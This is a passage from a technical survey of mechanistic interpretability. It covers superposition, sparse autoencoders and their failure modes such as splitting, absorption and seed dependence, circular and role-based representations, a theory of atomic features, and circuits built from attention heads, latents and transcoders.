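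If h is the sum above, it changes linearly with each zᵢ, so adding aᵢ to h gives exactly the vector that the layer would produce for an input with zᵢ one unit higher and everything else the same. The network's behaviour may not change proportionally, though. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling a layer's activations can switch neurons in later layers on or off.

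A layer can store features by adding them together even when a linear readout can't recover them accurately. Suppose a layer has one dimension and stores two features in opposite directions, so that its activation is h = z₁ − z₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, even if the features are very rare. A ReLU readout, max(0, h) for z₁ and max(0, −h) for z₂, fails only when both features are present, so it becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer.

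Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how much wider a layer must be if its features are to be read linearly. Suppose a layer stores m features, at most k of them are active at once, and the readout must be accurate for every such combination. If any readout method is allowed, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. A linear readout needs a width of at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k), and k² log m is enough. Ignoring the logarithms of k, doubling the number of simultaneously active features doubles the width needed when any method is allowed and quadruples it when the readout must be linear. In both cases the width grows only with the logarithm of m, so a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once.

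Being able to read a feature linearly doesn't imply that the layer represents it along a fixed direction, or that adding a vector along the readout direction has the same effect as changing the feature. Suppose a layer turns one feature z into h = (z, z²). The first coordinate equals z, but the direction of h changes with z. When z is 1, h is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) gives (2, 1), but an input with z = 2 would produce (2, 4), and later layers may treat the two vectors differently.

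Even where all three claims hold, the vector that reads a feature may differ from the one that changes it. Take a layer that stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8):

| | Direction that adds the feature | Vector that reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| Happy | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |

Each reading vector gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other, although the two directions overlap. Garg and colleagues show that linear reading depends on this relation between reading vectors and the other features' directions, and that the directions themselves don't have to be close to perpendicular. Adding (1, 0), the direction for "cat", to the activations raises the reading for "cat" by 1 and leaves the one for "happy" unchanged. Adding the reading vector for "cat" instead raises the reading for "cat" by 1.56 and lowers the one for "happy" by 0.94. A vector that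 reads a feature accurately is therefore not enough to show how to change that feature.

In 2024 Park and colleagues proved that linear reading and linear change can be expressed with the same vectors if one measures angles between directions in a suitable way. Researchers often cite this proof for the middle layers of a language model, but Lee and colleagues note that it covers only the last layer, where the network compares h directly with a vector for each possible next word.

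### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is easiest to see with three features in two dimensions. The most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the other two.

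| Features present | Activation vector | Readings | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, its overlap with the others (usually called interference) is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the result is exact. When two are present, the result contains the right features but at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the layer produces the same vector as for an input with no features, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

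Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature has the value 1 with probability p, independently of the others, and 0 otherwise. The total squared error across the three features is 0 when one is present, 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are, so its average is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features an axis each, drop the third, and always guess the third's average value. The average squared error is then p(1 − p).

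| Probability of each feature | Error with three features sharing | Error with one feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

The two errors are equal when p is one third. Sharing is better when p is smaller. Dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature occurs, while sharing causes one only when two features occur together, which is much less common when features are rare.

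This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, a single active feature would already cause errors in the other two readings. At p = 0.1, the average error would be 0.135 even with the best constant added to each reading, and dropping a feature would be better.

Larger layers have more room for superposition. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Any two features stored along such directions interfere only slightly, though the interference adds up if many features are active together.

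### Training toy models

The calculation above shows that superposition can pay, but not that training will find it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with small networks that compress a list of features and rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The list x has n features, and h has m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the transposed matrix Wᵀ reads the features back along the same directions. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors more heavily for features the experimenters marked as important.

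When the network had two dimensions for five features, what it stored depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, it gave each of the two most important features its own axis and did not store the other three. When they were zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

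The loss (the quantity that training reduces) explains the difference. For the version without a ReLU, it is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum falls when the network stores a feature at full strength, and the second rises when two directions overlap. With a ReLU and only one feature present, the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ costs nothing if it is negative, and a negative constant in b can cancel a small positive one. In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours. The networks with pentagons did learn slightly negative constants, together with slightly longer directions to make up for the lost strength.

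Elhage and colleagues found that the arrangement of features changed abruptly. With two features in one dimension, a small change in sparsity or importance could switch the best solution from dropping one feature to storing the two in opposite directions. In larger networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. The values clustered at one half for opposite pairs, two thirds for triangles, three quarters for tetrahedra and two fifths for pentagons. Features that never occurred together tended to be stored as opposites, which is consistent with Olah's example of cars and dogs.

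They had chosen the features and their sparsity themselves, and they suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their model. Shi and colleagues report that a different loss produces large mixed groups in cases where the original loss produces small regular shapes. The toy models therefore show that ordinary training can produce superposition under suitable conditions, but they don't show whether real networks meet those conditions.

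### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. The small layer that stores "in French" and "mentions a dog" has polysemantic neurons but no superposition, because the two features' directions are perpendicular.

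Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found another cause of polysemanticity while trying to train language models without superposition. They forced most neurons to be inactive, and in the extreme case allowed only one to be active at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Every input has exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D. The features are equally common, and each is followed by a different next word. The standard training loss for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct word.

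If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly for a quarter of inputs and is left with three equally likely words for the rest. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network is always left with two equally likely words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Nothing is in superposition, because the neuron only distinguishes A or B from C or D. When it is on, no decoder could recover from it which of A and B the input had.

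Under Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, the features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. They also describe experiments in which a layer had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there. Finding a neuron that represents several features therefore does not show whether superposition or the starting weights caused it.

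### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Because preventing superposition had not produced neurons with single meanings, Bricken and colleagues looked for features in the activations of a network that had already been trained. The method they used has its origins in neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field asked whether a principle much like Barlow's second dogma, that sensory systems use as few active cells as possible, could explain the receptive fields in V1. They described each small patch of a natural photograph as a weighted sum of patterns:

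patch ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

The set of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on is called a dictionary. A computer adjusted the dictionary to rebuild the patches accurately while keeping most of the weights c close to zero. The patterns it learned were small, had a definite orientation, and looked much like the receptive fields of simple cells, although nobody had programmed it to look for edges. The resemblance made it plausible that V1 uses a sparse code, but it did not show that the brain learns its receptive fields this way. In 1997 they extended the method to dictionaries with more patterns than a patch has pixels.

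Undoing superposition also requires a dictionary with more patterns than there are measurements. The activation vector takes the place of the patch, and the dictionary's patterns are the proposed feature directions. With more directions than dimensions, many sets of weights produce the same vector, but sparsity can single out one. In the three-feature example, when the first two features are present, the vector (0.5, 0.87) equals w₁ + w₂, but it also equals 1.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃. Among non-negative weights, only 1, 1 and 0 use fewer than three directions, so a decoder that searches for the fewest active features recovers the first two at full strength.

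Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, give a theoretical reason to expect this to work in trained networks. Results on networks trained for classification imply that their activations contain a linear mixture of the underlying features, and sparse recovery theory gives the conditions under which the features can be separated. These guarantees hold only under certain conditions, which investigators have to check for each network.

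A full search for the sparsest description is too slow for billions of vectors. A sparse autoencoder replaces it with one layer of weights and a ReLU. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes the latents f from an activation vector x, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is one latent, and the matching column of W_d is its direction. Training adjusts the matrices Wₑ and W_d and the constants bₑ and b_d to reduce

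L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes error in reconstructing the activation vector. The second penalizes the total activation of the latents, which in practice leaves most of them at zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The columns of W_d must have length 1, because otherwise training could make the second term arbitrarily small by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate.

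In the three-feature example, a dictionary made of the two axes and their opposites could rebuild every activation vector perfectly, but it would need two latents for the second feature, with values 0.5 and 0.87, which sum to 1.37. A dictionary that contains w₂ needs only one latent, with value 1. Since features usually occur alone, the second term favours the dictionary with the true directions.

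This term also makes the latents' values somewhat too small. If a latent's direction is exactly right and its true value is v, the loss is lowest when the latent equals v − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a value of 1 becomes 0.9, and any value below 0.1 becomes 0. Neither term measures whether people can understand a latent, or whether the rest of the network uses it.

Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder partly for speed and partly because a more powerful search might recover features that the network itself cannot extract. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same form as a transformer's MLP blocks, so the network could probably extract any feature that the autoencoder can.

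Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers had to choose the number of latents in each autoencoder, which ranged from 512 to 131,072, and they used one with 4,096 for most of the detailed study. They argued that a typical latent was easier to interpret than a typical neuron, but found no single score for judging whether an autoencoder had worked well.

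At about the same time, Cunningham and colleagues used the method on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found latents for properties such as words that begin with "w". In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One latent was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers raised its activation, the model's answers shifted to the bridge. The autoencoder's loss depends only on the activation vectors, not on what the model does with them, so the experiment gave separate evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour. It did not show that only this dictionary would work, and experiments by Leask and colleagues suggest that others would too.

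## Whether learned features are the basic units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's true features. Its latents would then be canonical units, which are unique, complete and indivisible. When an SAE falls short of this, it may have missed the network's basic features, or the network may not have any.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

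An SAE's output is a sum over its latents, so an experimenter can add a latent from one SAE to another. Leask and colleagues call this stitching and used it to test completeness. They worked with eight SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Suppose a property has a true strength of 1 and a small SAE reconstructs it at 0.9, for a squared error of 0.01. Adding a latent from a larger SAE that contributes 0.95 in the same direction raises the total to 1.85 and the error to 0.72, because the property is now counted twice. If the small SAE had no latent for the property, its error would be 1, and adding the same latent would cut it to 0.0025. Leask and colleagues call a latent from the larger SAE "novel" if it adds information the smaller SAE lacks. If it overlaps with what the smaller SAE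 already has, they call it a "reconstruction latent" and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below a threshold, which was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds after exploring the data, so the boundary between novel latents and the rest is approximate.

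In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match among the smallest SAE's 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues then converted the smallest SAE step by step into one with 12,288 latents. Adding novel latents and swapping reconstruction latents both lowered the error on average.

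These results show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but not whether a larger one would be complete. The error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304.

### Blue squares and Einstein

Some reconstruction latents in the larger SAE closely resembled several latents in the smaller one at once, as if the larger SAE had merged them. This suggests that larger dictionaries do more than fill gaps, which weakens the case for looking for canonical units by training ever larger ones.

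The sparsity term in the training loss can cause this. Suppose every input shows one shape (circle, square or triangle) in one colour (red, green or blue), and the network adds a direction of length 1 for the colour to a perpendicular direction of length 1 for the shape. An SAE can rebuild the result perfectly in two ways:

| | One latent per colour and per shape | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
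| Latents needed | 6 | 9 |
| Active for a blue square | 2 ("blue" and "square") | 1 ("blue square") |
| Total activation | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The single latent needs a value of only 1.41, the length of the diagonal. Since the sparsity term penalises total activation, training favours the nine latents, although they contain no information that the six lack. This requires a large dictionary, because with 100 colours and 100 shapes, the combinations need 10,000 latents, while the separate properties need only 200.

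In this example the basic properties exist by construction, but a large SAE still fails to find them because of its training objective. Merged latents in a real SAE are therefore not evidence that the network has no basic features.

Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It described each direction as a sum of about four parts from a set of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

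The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts it lists for a latent often leave out much of that latent's direction. It is also designed to find whatever a set of directions has in common, so it would find shared parts even if the directions overlapped for some reason other than merging. But the parts closely resembled the latents of a smaller, ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, trained on the network's activations. This makes it more likely that the large SAE had merged things the smaller one kept separate.

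### Splitting and absorption

A single latent in a small SAE can become several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. If latents kept splitting as SAEs grew, no SAE size would give the basic set of features. Some researchers decompose a network's weights instead, partly to avoid this problem.

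Feature absorption is a related failure that is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which one latent responds to words that start with L and another to the word "lion". Because "lion" always starts with L, the SAE can add the general latent's direction to that of the "lion" latent and leave the general latent inactive on that word. This reduces total activation from 2 to 1.41, as it did for the blue square. The general latent then seems to detect words that start with L but fails on "lion", and an investigator who looks only at the inputs that activate it will miss the exception.

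### Training the same autoencoder twice

If the latents were a network's only basic units, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this. Because the latents come out in a different order each time, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with one in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

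For a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42 per cent of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30 per cent. Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well, but its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no match in the other eight.

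Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary, and rose with longer training. These were TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero, with no penalty on total activation. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty, the kind Bricken and colleagues used, overlapped more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features that a model truly uses.

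### How much of the disagreement matters

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. They compared only decoder directions, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's, and found that an average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most latents were either very stable or very unstable. Results also varied with the type of SAE. JumpReLU, in the last row below, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

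| Type of SAE | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents mattered less than stable ones. Switching off four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for how rarely they were active, still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments much more often.

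Individual unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and squeezed 20 of the features into a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. They also found the plane repeatedly, but a given direction within it reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. With 20 features in two dimensions, an SAE has many almost equally good ways to divide the plane. All 100 features were real, so disagreement between SAEs cannot by itself show that a network has no basic features.

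More training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that SAEs trained on less data will eventually learn the same latents as SAEs trained on more, but only under certain conditions, including that all the best solutions contain the same latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data won't determine which one an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues also found that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether the latents have settled. For Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as a reference SAE trained on 500 million, yet only 2 per cent of their latents strictly matched the reference, compared with 29 per cent for SAEs trained on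 50 million.

Others have changed how SAEs are trained to make the results more repeatable. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) start with a single latent that reconstructs a vector x perfectly. If e is the latent's encoder vector and d its decoder direction, then x = (e · x)d. This makes x a multiple of d, so e · d must equal 1. They impose this condition on every latent and report more accurate reconstructions and better agreement between SAEs with different starting weights. They also warn that agreement can be an artefact. In separate work, they attribute the apparent high stability of an earlier method, Archetypal SAEs, to starting points that the runs shared.

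Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so in this case selecting for stability reduced accuracy only slightly.

Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for a unique set of units. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same answer every time on the same data, but its directions aren't necessarily the network's features.

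### Circles and other curves

All these tests assume that a basic unit, if there is one, is a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues challenged this by finding that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Suppose Monday lies at 0 degrees on a unit circle and each following day lies 51.4 degrees further round. The horizontal coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. Finding the day two days later means rotating by 102.9 degrees, which requires both coordinates.

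Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that such a circle is compatible with linear representation, because it lies in a plane, and a plane is linear just as a line is. The circle is a problem only for the view that a single direction is the unit.

Circles could also produce both splitting and seed dependence. Suppose a property, such as the time of day, can take any angle on a circle, and an SAE may use only one latent at a time to represent it. The squared error is then at most 19 per cent of the vector's squared length with seven evenly spaced latents, and at most 5 per cent with fourteen. Each increase in size gives finer latents and a lower error, although the network has only one property to represent. If all angles are equally common, rotating the whole set of latents by a few degrees gives a different dictionary that works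 just as well.

Directions can form a circle even when the features are separate and one-dimensional. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took the kind of toy network that Elhage and colleagues used and trained it on real text. They divided Wikipedia articles into blocks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each block contained. The network had to compress this list into 1,000 numbers and then rebuild it. Each word was a separate input, but the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

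The months form a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. In the toy models with independent features, overlap between directions mostly causes errors, but it can help when features occur together. If "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" raises the network's estimate that "Christmas" is present too, which is often correct. In 81 per cent of the test blocks containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction compared with when it appeared alone. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months moved to perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared.

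This result also weakens the evidence from meta-SAEs. A meta-SAE trained on these directions might well assign a shared part to "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, even though every word was defined as a separate feature.

Correlations don't explain every circle. Networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, also form circles, even when no two numbers occur together more often than any other two. Prieto and colleagues say that such a network represents values, in this case the sine and cosine of an angle, and needs them for the calculation. Accuracy fell from 100 to 94 per cent when they kept only the directions that carry these values and fixed the rest at their average, and to 3 per cent when they removed only those directions. They found much the same in a network that had learned the relative positions of American cities and built a map from two coordinates.

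The circle itself gives no reason to prefer one sine and cosine over another as a pair of one-dimensional features. Measuring the angle from a different starting point gives another sine and cosine, each a weighted sum of the old pair. So when a network calculates with a circle, the plane is a better candidate for the basic unit than any direction in it. This is a problem for the single direction as a unit, however it is found, but networks could still have basic units of more than one dimension. The toy network may explain why the months form a circle in real language models, but it does not show that the models make no use of the circle.

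### Words in their roles

Adding word vectors together loses the order of the words. If "cats" is the vector (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), then, ignoring the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (4, 3).

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks solve this by multiplication. Each word, or filler, has a vector, and so does each role, such as subject or object. The network multiplies every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector, which gives a grid of products, and then adds the grids. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the grids are:

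| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The first column of each grid contains the subject, and the second contains the object. With less convenient role vectors, the numbers look jumbled, but a linear calculation can still recover each filler exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to a network's activation vectors, adding one linear step to turn the grid into a vector of the right length. When they replaced the real vectors with the formula's output, the network's behaviour hardly changed. They report this for small networks and for seven language models, one of which, GPT-OSS-20b, they studied on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever"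 to a different role, and the network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

An SAE could describe the same vectors with a separate latent for each pair of word and role, such as "cats as subject". For 10,000 words and 10 roles, that would take 100,000 latents, while the formula needs 10,010 vectors. McCoy and colleagues doubt that networks store each pair separately, partly because their formula also worked for pairs it had not been fitted to. After being fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, the formula still gave the right vector for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

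The pairs resemble the blue squares in having parts, but a meta-SAE would be unsuitable for separating them because it breaks features into parts that are added together, and the parts of these pairs are multiplied. If McCoy and colleagues are right, a flat list of directions omits part of how the network builds its representations. This limits SAEs and any account that treats each pair as basic. The fillers and roles could be basic units, although in these experiments the researchers proposed them in advance and fitted only their vectors.

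### A theory with basic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that networks have basic features, which they call atomic. They start from the additive form of the linear representation hypothesis and assume that at most K features are active for any input, and that the feature directions are spread out enough to recover the active ones.

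They use this to prove a kind of uniqueness. Suppose that every combination of K features occurs, and that the features' strengths vary freely within each combination. Then no other dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer active features, and no other dictionary of the same size can do so with the same number. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active features for some inputs.

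In the blue squares example, the nine combined latents use one active latent where the basic features use two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because colour and shape always had a strength of 1. If the strengths varied, an input with strong blue and a weak square would point in a different direction from one with weak blue and a strong square, and no single latent could rebuild both. Whether the theorem applies to a network therefore depends on how varied the network's representations are.

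Peng and colleagues also prove that an SAE too small to hold every atomic feature will still recover the most common ones, provided that training comes close to the best possible loss and that the number of active latents is right. They derive three predictions:

- Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
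- A large enough SAE should have latents for both a general feature and its special cases.

The tests used two models that turn a whole text into one vector, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of texts shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis on the same collections gave an overlap of at most 15 per cent, so similarity between the collections probably doesn't explain the overlap between SAEs.

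The third prediction goes against the usual account of splitting, because it implies a general latent that disappears as SAEs grow should eventually come back. Peng and colleagues found cases of this. For each word beginning, the table gives the proportion of words that activated the general latent for words starting with "a".

| Latents in the SAE | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
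|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" had absorbed the general one. The largest SAE had both the general latent and the separate ones. Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available. With room for only one pet latent, an SAE learns a blend that responds to all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and with room for three, it learns "pet", "dog" and "cat".

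The general latent also stopped disappearing when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. This suggests that much splitting comes from limiting the number of active latents too strictly, so it is evidence against that training choice more than against the idea that features are basic units. Loosening the limit may have a drawback, though, because Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues both found that TopK SAEs agreed less from run to run when more latents could be active.

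Peng and colleagues also reply to the objection from curved shapes. As one feature weakens and another strengthens, their sum traces a curve, even if their directions are perpendicular. They report that small sets of latents reproduce the curves for dates and colours. This shows how atomic features could produce such shapes, but it doesn't rule out that a network sometimes uses a curve as a whole.

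The experiments are the best evidence so far that some latents do not depend on the dictionary's size or the exact training data. The theory itself remains less certain. The experiments used a single vector for each text, and Peng and colleagues call for repeating the tests on residual streams, where most of the work on splitting and seed dependence was done. They also use the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms when they break down the latents of small SAEs, which assumes that the largest SAE's latents are close to basic.

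The theory is also hard to refute with results on seed dependence, because it guarantees the recovery of so few features. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. So a dictionary four times as large has twice as many guaranteed features, but they make up half as large a share of it. The low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in large SAEs is therefore compatible with atomic features, but equally compatible with a network that has a few thousand common, stable features and no single correct way to divide up the rest.

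## Circuits and the choice of their parts

Neurons, directions and latents each belong to one layer, but a network usually needs several layers to produce a behaviour. To explain the behaviour, an investigator has to show how parts in different layers work together. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation said to produce a particular behaviour. Its nodes are the parts, and its edges are the connections through which one part affects another.

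Olah and colleagues took the edges of their circuits directly from the weights. In Inception-V1, for example, the circuit for the car neuron has edges from earlier neurons that detect windows and wheels. Such an account is testable, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when a weight changes.

The next layer spreads "car" over neurons that detect dogs. If the car neuron connects to four dog neurons with a weight of 0.5 each, a circuit whose nodes are neurons has four edges, which makes cars look like evidence of dogs. If the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is a node instead, the circuit has one edge, from "car" in one layer to "car" in the next, with a weight of 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Both circuits describe the same weights. Using circuits as the unit of description therefore doesn't remove the choice of parts, because an investigator must choose the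 nodes before drawing a circuit.

In a language model, any attention head or MLP block can affect any later one through the residual stream, so edges can skip layers. The strength of an effect often depends on the text, so an edge usually measures influence on particular inputs. Researchers tend to count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

### Heads, latents and transcoders

One of the first detailed circuits for a language model had whole attention heads as its nodes. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and another group copies the remaining name. Heads are convenient nodes because they are already components of the model and there are few of them.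 But one head can carry information about many things, and a circuit of heads doesn't show which information matters for the behaviour.

Samuel Marks and colleagues later built circuits from much finer parts, SAE latents. An SAE does not reconstruct activation vectors exactly, so these circuits need extra nodes for the error, and nobody can say what an error node stands for. The available nodes also depend on dictionary size, because latents split as the dictionary grows.

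A transcoder has nearly the same form as an SAE but a different task. An SAE rebuilds the vector it receives, while a transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

MLP(h) ≈ W_d f + b_d

Replacing an MLP block with a transcoder makes the edges of a circuit simpler. With SAE latents before and after the block, the effect of one latent on another varies with the input because the block's nonlinear function lies between them. With transcoders, if one latent writes along a direction d and a latent in a later transcoder reads with a vector e, the direct connection between them has the fixed strength d · e. If d · e is 0.6 and the first latent has the value 2, it adds 1.2 to the input of the second latent's ReLU.

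In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic drew attribution graphs using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to the outputs of several MLP blocks. An attribution graph shows which latents were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later latents and to the next token. To keep the contributions additive, the method holds each head's attention weights at their values for that prompt, so the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one word and not another. A transcoder might also predict a block's output correctly through steps the block doesn't take.

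### Scoring a circuit

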